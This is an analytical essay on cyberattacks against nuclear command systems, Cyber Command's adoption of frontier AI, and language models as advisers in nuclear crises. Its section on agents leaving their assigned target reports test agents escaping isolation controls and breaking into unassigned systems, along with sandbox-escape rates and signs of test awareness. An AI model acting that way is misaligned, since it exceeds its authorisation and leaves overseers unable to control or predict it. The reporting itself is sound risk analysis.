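Acton explains why shared systems are dangerous but says less about which are most dangerous. Schneider takes up that question in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. She treats a nuclear force as a network of nodes, such as radars, aircraft and command posts, and the paths between them. A node with many connections is a hub. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but it can collapse when one hub fails. The internet can lose many nodes at random and keep working.

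As a hypothetical example, if an attacker has a 30 percent chance of disabling any one processing centre, a state with a single centre has a 30 percent chance of losing all its processing. If the state has three centres that the attacker must defeat independently, the chance falls to about 3 percent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if all three run the same faulty software, one exploit might disable them together, and the chance could be close to 30 percent again.

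Schneider combines this contrast with a second one, between networks that nuclear forces share with conventional forces and networks that only nuclear forces use. She expects each combination to create a different problem.

| | A few large hubs, few paths | Many small nodes, many paths |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
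| Separate from conventional forces | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Hardest to disable, but least efficient and most expensive |

The invented State B belongs in the top left. Its processing centre is worth attacking in an ordinary conflict, and A did not intend the nuclear side effect. If B had kept a separate hub for nuclear warning, A would have known exactly what it was attacking. A separate hub makes an innocent mistake less likely, but it also gives an attacker who wants to disarm B a clear target and more confidence in a first strike. Spreading a shared network over many small nodes removes the tempting target but makes the network more complex. The people who run it may not know which parts depend on which, and an attack or a fault may surprise them while their weapons are on alert.

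These predictions come from network theory and cannot be tested against real cases, because hacking has never led to nuclear use. The table shows which kind of network Schneider thinks is most prone to each outcome, but not how likely any outcome is. A real state also does not fit into a single category, because its sensors, weapons and command posts have different structures.

During most of the Cold War, nuclear warning depended on a few satellites that rarely supported conventional operations. States such as the United States now have many more sensors, most of which serve both nuclear and conventional purposes. Hacking one sensor achieves little, and disabling many would take a separate exploit and separate access for each type. But the sensors send their data to a few processing centres, and Schneider thinks attacks on these centres are much more likely to cause inadvertent escalation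 than attacks on the sensors, because the centres are valuable targets even in a limited conventional war.

**Weapons.** The United States and Russia have fewer aircraft, submarines and missiles for nuclear use than they had in the Cold War, and the scarce aircraft often have conventional missions too. A state that relied only on aircraft could lose its whole force to one flaw in how they receive orders or navigate. Schneider thinks a flaw hidden in many weapons at once, for example in a shared computer chip, would create the strongest temptation to strike first. She considers this very unlikely because an attacker would have to get into the supply chain years ahead. She worries more about an aircraft or missile crew on high alert whose equipment starts to fail under a cyberattack, and who must decide quickly whether a nuclear attack has begun.

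States deliberately keep command posts few so that no rogue officer can order a launch. Losing one could disable much of the force, which makes command posts the most attractive target for a state planning a deliberate first strike, but they are also the hardest to hack. Among the links between them, cables on a state's own territory are fairly secure, while satellite ground stations stay in one place and are easier to jam.

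### Why false data may be worse than a blackout

Schneider thinks the most likely dangerous attack would corrupt a processing centre's data while leaving the centre running. Cutting off its power or cooling would probably have little lasting effect, because such centres have generators and manual backups. It would also alert the operators that something was wrong, which false data would not do. She expects false data to become easier to insert as attackers learn to send malicious code by radio into systems with no internet connection.

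False data can do harm even if operators don't believe it. Finding one altered reading may make them distrust the rest, including those that show no incoming attack. That distrust could lead a state to put its nuclear forces on alert and delegate launch authority in advance, which makes accidental use more likely.

A would not want to show B a false nuclear attack, since B might launch in response. A is more likely to hide a real attack, much as the Stuxnet code sent reassuring readings to the control room at Natanz. B is therefore probably less likely to see missiles faked by A on its radar than to find evidence of tampering and wonder what A has been hiding. Someone outside the conflict might care less about the consequences of faking an attack, though they would need the same rare access.

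Two kinds of sensor protect against false data only if an attacker cannot reach a point where their data comes together. Suppose radars and satellites each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. Now suppose both send their data through one centre, and tampering or a fault there produces a false alarm on both channels once in 10,000 days. The two sensors would then seem to confirm each other's false alarm about once in 27 years. These numbers are invented, but they show why a government should ask where its sensors' data comes together as well as how many sensors it has.

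Schneider sees one reason for hope in how cautious people have so far been about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspect a cyber problem. That caution would protect B from acting on false missile warnings, but it could also lead B to dismiss a real one, and a rival that expected this might be bolder.

### Reasons to think the danger is smaller

An attacker would find it very hard to cause a lasting blackout of a nuclear command system. Acton calls a permanent cyber "kill switch" fanciful and thinks an attacker could at best hope for a "pause button". Nuclear states have several ways to send launch orders, and an attack would probably delay some longer than others. Given enough time, a state could use methods that involve no electronics. Lonergan and Lonergan similarly find serious cyberattacks in general difficult to plan and unreliable in their effects, but they make an exception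 for nuclear command where conventional and nuclear systems depend on each other.

Uncertainty about the result could also restrain an attacker, since few leaders would risk their cities on an exploit they could not fully test. Three Russian experts quoted by Acton, including a retired general of the missile forces, thought in 2017 that their country's nuclear command was probably not vulnerable because it is isolated and well protected. But another prominent Russian scholar called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new threats. In *Entanglement*, the same three experts, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov, warn that Russian politicians and officers underestimate the risk that a conventional war will turn nuclear, because they assume that any escalation would be deliberate.

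These arguments apply most strongly to a planned first strike. Even there, an hour's disruption may be enough for an attacker who intends to bomb the missiles during it, and many wargame players were ready to attack nuclear command without knowing how long the effect would last. The arguments are much weaker for an incidental attack. A's uncertainty about whether it could disable B's nuclear warning did not restrain it, because A did not know it was attacking nuclear warning. Redundancy would have helped B only if B's leaders trusted the backup. Their beliefs about A's abilities could matter more than A's actual abilities, and AI that finds flaws faster may make them believe A can do more.

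### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy would be for both sides to promise not to hack each other's nuclear command systems, but Schneider and colleagues object that neither could check whether the other was keeping the promise. Acton suggests that the threat of discovery might deter violations anyway, because each side would be searching its own networks and could respond in kind. He points to the 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking. Three years later, American counterintelligence officials assessed that Chinese hacking had declined.

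The promise about trade secrets is a useful precedent, but not a close one. A company can survive if such a promise is broken, but a state that responds in kind to an intrusion in its nuclear command would add a second dangerous intrusion. Each side also has a defensive reason to cheat, since spying on the other's nuclear forces might give early warning of an attack. Where nuclear and conventional forces share systems, the two sides would have to agree on which systems the promise covered, and a state might have to reveal its most sensitive connections to get them protected.

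Acton's smaller proposal avoids some of these problems. Each state could require its head of government to approve any operation against a rival's nuclear command, including shared networks, and tell the other states about this requirement. Planners would also have to offer at least one option that did not target those systems. The proposal would have helped in the hypothetical case only if someone had known that B's centre handled nuclear warning.

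Global Security Review's *Hacking the Apocalypse* recommends that democracies publicly warn that intrusions into military command systems, even harmless ones, could bring a military response. The warning would not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. The article accepts that such a warning might lower the threshold for nuclear use, and that a response based on a mistaken attribution could be disastrous. A warning that covers harmless intrusions also covers spying, so a government would have to either respond to routine spying or show that it did not mean what it said.

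In 2018, the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command systems. Acton thinks this threat is so disproportionate that rivals may dismiss it, and that milder wording could do more to make them aware of the danger. A warning can deter only attackers who know which systems it protects, and they may not know that a shared network also supports nuclear forces.

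Separating nuclear from conventional networks would deal with this more directly, but governments combined them for convenience, flexibility and lower cost, according to *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a CSIS study. Acton and colleagues expect cost to be the main obstacle for Russia. China may have a further reason to refuse, because an enemy may hesitate to attack conventional missiles if it might hit nuclear ones. Schneider also objects that separating the networks while still running each through a single hub makes an incidental attack less likely but gives a deliberate attacker a better target.

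Schneider says that states that fear a deliberate first strike can either add overlapping processing centres and command posts, which is the safest option but the most expensive, or protect their existing hubs better, which is cheaper but less safe. A government could never prove that its defences would hold, so in a crisis its leaders might still doubt that they could launch a second strike. However, adding centres and posts also adds the complexity that Schneider associates with accidents. The United States takes a simpler measure with its missile submarines. It does not track them on patrol, so a hacker in its command networks cannot learn where they are. Acton suggests that states could do the same with mobile missiles on land, though they would have less control over those missiles once they had dispersed.

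One backup centre running different software might have let State B's officers see within minutes that no missiles were coming, as long as A's hackers had not disabled that centre too.

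## Frontier AI models and US Cyber Command

In the CSIS wargame about a Russian attack, players in cyber roles had nothing ready to use against Russia and expected to need weeks to prepare. The Pentagon hopes AI will shorten such waits. Sutton (2026), the assistant secretary responsible for cyber policy, called for using frontier models across the whole range of cyber operations when she testified to the House Armed Services Committee in April 2026. She also wanted cyber forces to give the president "increased optionality across the conflict continuum", including ways to respond to threats in a crisis. Her best example was the capture of Nicolás Maduro, in which cyber operations accompanied a raid rather than replacing it.

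### Funding and plans

Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that Cyber Command got its first dedicated AI funding in 2026. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the command requested $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October. These requests show the command's plans but not its current capabilities. Its AI work is also scattered. One official told Matishak that everyone was doing their own "home brew" version, and other sources wanted Ronzelle Green, who became chief AI officer in September, to bring the projects together.

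Green's predecessor, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios in the spring that the command was testing commercial models and building systems that would let operators switch between them. He was willing to include open-source models made in China. He ruled out full autonomy, saying "we would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool".

The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* summarises a Politico report from May that General Joshua Rudd, who leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, had announced a joint task force in an internal email. The task force is to work out how to run AI companies' models safely on the most highly classified networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and the NSA supplies most of the technical expertise. Politico's report doesn't show that operators were already using the models for attacks.

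The most specific public plan is for defence. In October, Army Cyber Command had "mapped out" an entire network protection team of AI agents (Lawrence 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). Its commander said the same month that his staff were still refining how humans oversee AI (Ceder 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

### Claude Mythos

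The arrival of models that find security flaws faster than the best human hackers prompted the task force, according to Politico. The AI company Anthropic had announced one such model, Claude Mythos, in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of the harm it could do. The Pentagon had by then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which in theory barred the department and its contractors from working with the company. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

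The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had access to Mythos anyway. The best-supported use is defensive. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems and that it had identified some flaws within hours. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a hearing, citing Rudd as his source: the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. But the official cautioned that finding a flaw within hours does not mean exploiting it within hours. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

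There is less evidence of offensive use. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays an unconfirmed June report that the NSA was using the model offensively and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. A month earlier, Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Plans to Adopt and Weaponize Latest Cyber-Capable AI Models* said only that the Pentagon would probably explore offensive use of Mythos, though Anthropic had told Politico it was open to the idea. The Pentagon also reportedly had an earlier Claude model on its classified networks during the Maduro raid. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is turning cyber operations into strategic weapons, but acknowledges that AI's role in the raid is unclear.

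Access to any one model can also disappear. In June the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for all customers. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). In a letter quoted by the Associated Press, more than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift its order, calling the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, Novotny's plan to switch between models makes sense, and so does the fear that rivals will soon have similar tools.

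The dispute was still in court in late 2026. A federal appeals court had upheld the supply-chain designation in September, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access, but it does not show that Cyber Command uses the model.

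### The December dispute over cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies restricted access to the findings and plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027.

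The argument is over whether such research should continue. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had asked the companies to pause it, but could not establish whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. Anthropic and OpenAI replied that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

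Both sides have a point, because a discovery can help defenders if it stays secret until they replace the weak system, and attackers if it leaks before then. Schneider lists encryption among the obstacles to hacking a command post. In a nuclear standoff, the immediate effect may be that a government reads about American AI weakening encryption and starts to doubt its own communications, even if its military uses methods that these discoveries do not affect.

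### Where AI speeds up an operation

The July article *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes research that found attackers using AI to identify flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of break-ins. But using AI at one stage of an attack does not necessarily make that stage fast or reliable, and the measured gains are uneven.

The evidence is strongest for AI's ability to find software flaws. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 86 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Bahrami and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report from February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software. In both cases the AI could read the code. A rival's missile-warning software is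 not published, so an attacker may first have to steal it.

**Gaining access.** In one study, 54 percent of recipients clicked on deceptive emails written and sent by AI, about the same rate as for emails by human experts and far higher than for generic ones. Such emails help an attacker reach an office worker on the internet, but they are much less useful against a system with no outside connection, such as the controllers at Natanz, where engineers and spies had to carry the code in by hand. AI might help identify a useful employee, but someone still has to enter the facility.

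Anthropic found that a Chinese hacking group had used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. The group used it for 12 of the 14 categories of hacking activity in a standard reference list. Russian military hackers have used malware that relies on an AI model to identify which of a victim's documents are worth stealing. In these cases, AI sorted information from ordinary networks, and models have plenty of material about such networks to learn from. A nuclear command system also depends on private procedures and on people, and a model cannot predict from a network map what a duty officer will do when a screen goes blank.

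**Preparing and testing the effect.** Stuxnet's builders could practise on Libyan centrifuges. AI could help simulate a system that nobody can obtain, but the simulation would include only what the attacker already knew, so a successful test would reveal little about the parts left out. Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to help more after the test, by monitoring the target for changes and maintaining several means of access to it.

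They offer Israel as an example. Israeli hackers, by their account, disabled about 80 percent of Iran's petrol stations in 2021 and about 70 percent in December 2023, although Iran had had two years to improve its defences. They argue that maintaining access across so many Iranian industries is more than people could manage without AI. This is an inference. They present no direct evidence that AI kept the hackers inside the petrol stations, and the earlier attack came before today's frontier models. (Two of the five authors work for a company that builds AI hacking agents, and two for Cisco, which sells security products.)

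Bahrami and colleagues note that governments lack an accepted way to compare the damage from cyber and physical attacks. AI can sort incoming reports quickly, but an attacker who disables a network may also lose the access needed to see whether the attack worked. Hackers who damaged an Iranian steel mill in 2022 reportedly used the plant's cameras to check that the floor was clear of people. An attacker who disables a launch system has no such camera, and a failed launch would be the clearest proof that the attack succeeded.

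A hypothetical example shows how much the remaining obstacles matter. Suppose an operation takes 20 months to prepare, about as long as the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid did, and AI makes some of the stages ten times faster.

| Stage | Without AI | AI speeds up finding flaws only | AI speeds up everything except access | The same, with access already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 5 months | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
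| Gaining access | 5 months | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Learning the target | 6 months | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Preparing and testing | 3 months | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Approval | 1 month | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 20 months | 15.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Stages can overlap, and easy targets take far less time. But in this example, making the work AI does best ten times faster saves less than a quarter of the total time. Even a state that already has access needs about six weeks, which is too long for most crises. AI is therefore more likely to keep existing options usable than to create a new one against a well-protected target after a standoff has begun.

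### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Defenders can use AI to find the same flaws and fix them. The automated systems in DARPA's competition also repaired 68 percent of the planted flaws. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw that attackers were about to exploit, and it was repaired 48 hours after detection. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO staff built and deployed AI agents in a November 2026 exercise with OpenAI's help. OpenAI argues in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that defenders have a temporary advantage because the best tools have not yet spread.

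Bahrami and colleagues think attackers currently gain more from AI than defenders do. Defenders have to protect every way into a system because an attacker needs only one. They also have to satisfy procurement and compliance rules before they can use AI on a working system, while attackers can run models without restrictions. A fix that is ready in 48 hours may take months to reach a military network that operators are afraid to switch off.

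*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considers how AI would change each. For instance, defenders design and can monitor their own networks, while attackers choose the target and the time. Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer, which seems true of nuclear systems too. AI could make modern, well-maintained command systems harder to penetrate while leaving old systems that are hard to patch more exposed.

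Better defence also carries a risk during a standoff. A government that searches its own networks with a new AI model may discover a years-old intrusion just when the discovery is most dangerous. The same search in peacetime would make both countries safer.

### More options ready in time

The optimistic argument about escalation is that AI will give leaders cyber options to use instead of strikes. If AI agents track changes in many target networks and repair lost access, a president is more likely to have a usable option when a crisis starts. In Valeriano and Jensen's experiment, people with cyber options made milder plans. In a real crisis, a cyber option can have this effect only if it is ready to use.

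Bahrami and colleagues go further and argue that AI could make the effects of cyber operations comparable to those of bombing. They compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If hackers disable ten substations a day and engineers restore eight, the blackout grows by two substations a day, even though each failure is reversible. An operation like that could replace an air campaign, which a six-hour blackout could not do.

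However, it would lose the mildness that makes a cyber operation a good off-ramp. Weeks without electricity would kill people, and the victim's leaders would have little reason to care that no aircraft had crossed the border. AI could help with smaller operations that stay mild, but Trump's decision in June 2019 suggests that such operations do not by themselves persuade a leader to cancel a strike. Having more options ready also means keeping more intruders inside rivals' networks, and any of them might be discovered during a standoff.

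### Pressure to use an exploit before losing it

When defenders repair flaws faster, attackers have reason to act sooner. Suppose a defender has a 1 percent chance each day of finding and closing a particular flaw. An exploit that relies on that flaw has an 87 percent chance of surviving a two-week standoff. If AI raises the defender's daily chance to 10 percent, the exploit's chance of survival falls to 23 percent. A leader who might need the exploit late in the standoff therefore has reason to use it at the start, before diplomacy has had time to work. The wargame with an exploit against nuclear command gave some warning of this, because its players knew that their access might not last.

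However, AI may also make exploits easier to replace. A state that can find a new one within a week loses little by waiting. Bahrami and colleagues think this could even solve the commitment problem, because a state could reveal one exploit to make a threat credible and still have others. The threat would depend on the state's ability to keep finding flaws, as a nuclear threat depends on having more than one missile.

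This works better for ordinary networks than for nuclear command. A state may have many ways into a large telecommunications company but perhaps only one into an isolated launch system, obtained years earlier through a spy or a supplier, and AI cannot quickly replace it. The pressure to act early is therefore likely to be strongest against nuclear systems, where early use is most dangerous. A careful leader might instead refuse to build a war plan around a way in that will probably stop working, but many of the wargame's players did not.

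### Provocation by a third party

A third party could carry out a cyberattack during a standoff. For example, an extremist group that wants two nuclear rivals to fight could break into a military supplier in one country and leave evidence that points to the other. The victim would already be expecting an attack and would have an obvious suspect. Disabling a system that a rival would target before an air raid may be enough to put forces on alert, even if the group never reaches a nuclear system.

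AI could lower the skill required for cyberattacks. Lohn describes terrorist groups as sometimes well funded but historically weak in technical ability, which makes them the kind of attacker a capable model could help most. In spring 2026 Anthropic estimated that tools comparable to Mythos could be widely available within six to 24 months. Konkel and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* that attackers already used AI in recent break-ins to American and Canadian systems. Attackers without government backing caused alarm as early as 1998, when American officials suspected Iraq of an intrusion that teenagers had carried out.

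The 1998 case is also somewhat reassuring because investigators found the culprits and the United States did not retaliate. Hacktivists were active during the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan without visibly making it worse, though most of their targets were minor. A group that wanted to do more would still have to gain access and knowledge, with fewer spies than a state. Intelligence agencies may use AI to identify attackers faster. But a provocation only has to deceive a government until its leaders decide what to do. Players in the CSIS game about China blamed Beijing based on low-confidence intelligence.

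### Agents that leave their assigned target

An AI agent might also cause an incident that its own government did not order. OpenAI has described a similar failure in internal tests of its models' hacking ability, which it ran with reduced safeguards to measure the full risk. The agents got around controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. If a military agent did the same during a standoff, the owner of the compromised system would see it as an attack by the agent's government.

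Failure rates vary greatly between models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's tests in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, which testers had deliberately weakened to see whether the models would use the openings. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, the model that parts of the NSA lost in June. Because the testers left these openings on purpose, the figures do not estimate how often an agent would attack the wrong country. The lower figure may also be too reassuring, because Mythos 5.2's output often included suspicions that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

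Even a low failure rate matters when an organisation runs many agents. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Failure rate per run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.1% | 27% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

At an assumed failure rate of 1 percent, a command that sends out 100 agents will probably have at least one failure. Most failures might be harmless. If one in 50 failures touched something the rival considered sensitive, the chance of at least one such incident among the 100 agents would be about 2 percent. Failures may also not be independent, because copies of the same model share the same weaknesses. This would make it more likely that no agents fail, but also more likely that many fail at once.

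*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some security experts consider these risks manageable because they think familiar security measures and policy choices can largely control AI agents. An organisation can limit which machines an agent can reach, give it passwords that soon expire, and stop it when it does something unexpected. But an attacker does not control which machines an agent can reach on an opponent's network, and cannot stop the agent without a connection, which the agent may have to give up to stay hidden. OpenAI's agents got past controls even on a network that the company itself ran.

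Novotny's answer was human oversight and testing. He told Axios that the command would know in advance about a country's hospitals and schools, and would then "prove it out" to make sure that a model did what it should. That could take hundreds of tests, because an agent that fails 1 percent of the time would have a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 tests without a failure, and about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300. Operators who switch models would also have to start testing again, as the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 shows.

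### Safeguards for government use of company models

*AI-Cyber Operations* (Bearman, 2026) argues that government and industry must create appropriate safeguards together if the United States is to lead in this field. The two disagree about who should set the limits. Anthropic wanted to restrict some military uses of its models, and the government refused. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A commander would not want a supplier to be able to disable a tool during an operation. But if suppliers set no limits, the public depends on the military to police itself, mostly in secret.

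Testing before release is less controversial. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June, companies can let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. The NSA has a leading role and wants access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The programme is voluntary and tests whether a model is dangerous in general, not whether Cyber Command can confine it to its intended target. The NSA might also learn about flaws that it would rather exploit than report.

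OpenAI wants governments to require everyone who builds, hosts or uses frontier models to secure the systems they control, and to apply the lessons of incidents like its own to monitoring and emergency response. Sutton likewise told Congress that the military must protect its models from tampering, starting with their training data. These measures would make it harder for a rival to turn an American agent against its owners, but they would not determine which targets the agent may attack.

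Acton's proposal that a head of government approve any operation against a rival's nuclear command systems could be extended to agents. An agent that found such a system would have to stop and wait for permission, even if the system offered the quickest route to its target. A list of systems the agent may enter would be safer than a list of places to avoid, because no list of hospitals and missile bases will include every network they depend on. Neither rule would protect against a hidden link to nuclear warning like the one in State B's processing centre.

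## AI models as advisers in nuclear crises

In the invented standoff over an island, State A's president ordered a cyber operation against State B's coastal radars without knowing that they shared a processing centre with B's nuclear warning system. An AI model advising the president might have found this connection, or might have missed it, as A's planners did.

### What AI decision support does

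AI decision support helps people understand a situation and choose a response, while people keep the authority to act. In State A it might work like this:

1. A model reads radar tracks, intercepted messages and intelligence reports as they arrive, and puts the most urgent warnings first.
2. It proposes responses, such as a protest, a blockade, a cyber operation or an air strike, and estimates the risks of each.
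3. It predicts how B would react to each one.
4. Staff check the results and give the president a short list.

Each step might take minutes instead of hours. A could use the time it saves to think, or it could act sooner, which would leave B less time to find out what was happening. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that models process more data than people, and faster, but adds that bargaining in a crisis also depends on imagining the opponent's position, understanding the non-material harms of war, and sometimes slowing things down until people are calmer.

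In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish models that give advice from models that can act on their own. They consider advice the more likely and safer use, but warn that officials who depend on a model may carry out its proposals with little thought, so that the model would in practice make the decisions.

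### Military use and promises of human control

The American military already uses large language models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites the Pentagon's launch of the GenAI.mil platform in December 2025 and a March 2026 Washington Post report that described Anthropic's Claude as central to the American campaign in Iran. Neither example shows a model advising a leader in a nuclear standoff.

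Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to a count by the Arms Control Association that Jensen and colleagues cite. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, which leaves out Israel and North Korea. In 2023 American legislators introduced a bill to require human oversight of nuclear strike decisions.

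These promises cover only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, so a model could still sort the warnings and write the list of options from which a leader chooses. They also don't cover cyber operations, even those that disable a network carrying nuclear warnings. Acton's proposal that heads of government approve such operations would fill part of this gap.

### Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, rather than their advisers. The two powers were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

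On each turn, the two models moved at the same time. Each assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities, with protests, sanctions and conventional attacks in between.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached or passed what Payne labels tactical nuclear use on this scale. But the count includes threats to destroy cities, and in three cases a state made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so actual use may have been a little less common. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that sometimes escalated a nuclear-level action beyond what the model had chosen.

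Payne reports that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, but this holds only for the eight options he classed as de-escalation, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. In 45 actions, about 7 percent of the total, models chose to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions. This is a withdrawal in the ordinary sense, though they conceded nothing beyond it.

The game also penalized concessions, because the side that chose the harsher action gained territory and a large enough lead won the game. Some scenarios added to the pressure to escalate, and the leaders in one were told that "success requires decisive nuclear action". People who wanted to win might have behaved similarly, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

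Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It reached the nuclear-use part of the scale in one of the six sides it played without a deadline and in all eight it played with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. A model that looks cautious in a test without a deadline may therefore not stay cautious in a crisis, when a leader may have to respond by tomorrow.

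The accident rule resembles a cyber operation with an unexpected side effect. The state that had the accident knew it was unintended, but its rival saw only a harsher action. Models could explain an accident in their public statements, but some wrote plans to exploit it. Gemini, for instance, wrote that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was and that it would use this impression to secure its gains.

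The games also tested how well models predict reactions. Claude's forecasts fell within 50 points of the rival's actual move 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.2 and 51 percent for Gemini. That margin is wide. Recalling an ambassador scored 10 points on the scale and exchanging artillery fire scored 60, so a forecast of artillery fire counted as accurate even if the rival only recalled its ambassador. A president choosing between a cyber operation and an air strike would need a much more precise forecast.

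### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen, who also developed the off-ramp theory with Valeriano, worked with colleagues to test how models advise real states. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios, 76 on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

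| Model | Recommended a nuclear threat | Recommended nuclear use | Gave the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 22% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | Under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 15% | 0.9% | 37% |

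Models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, but they recommended threatening to use them much more often. For 24 percent of the escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 percent of the time in a particular crisis and five officers each ask it once, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation (1 − 0.8⁵). If the officers don't compare answers, the president's briefing may depend on which of them writes it. A consistent model isn't necessarily cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent and also recommended nuclear use most often.

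The models' answers depended heavily on which state they were advising. Across all models, 31 percent of answers for North Korea were nuclear threats or nuclear use, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear policies that a good adviser should take into account, and North Korean law does provide for early use. But the benchmark has no correct answers or human expert responses for comparison, so it cannot show whether the gap is realistic or exaggerated. If models predict an opponent's behaviour in the same way, an exaggerated gap could make American officials too quick to expect a North Korean launch.

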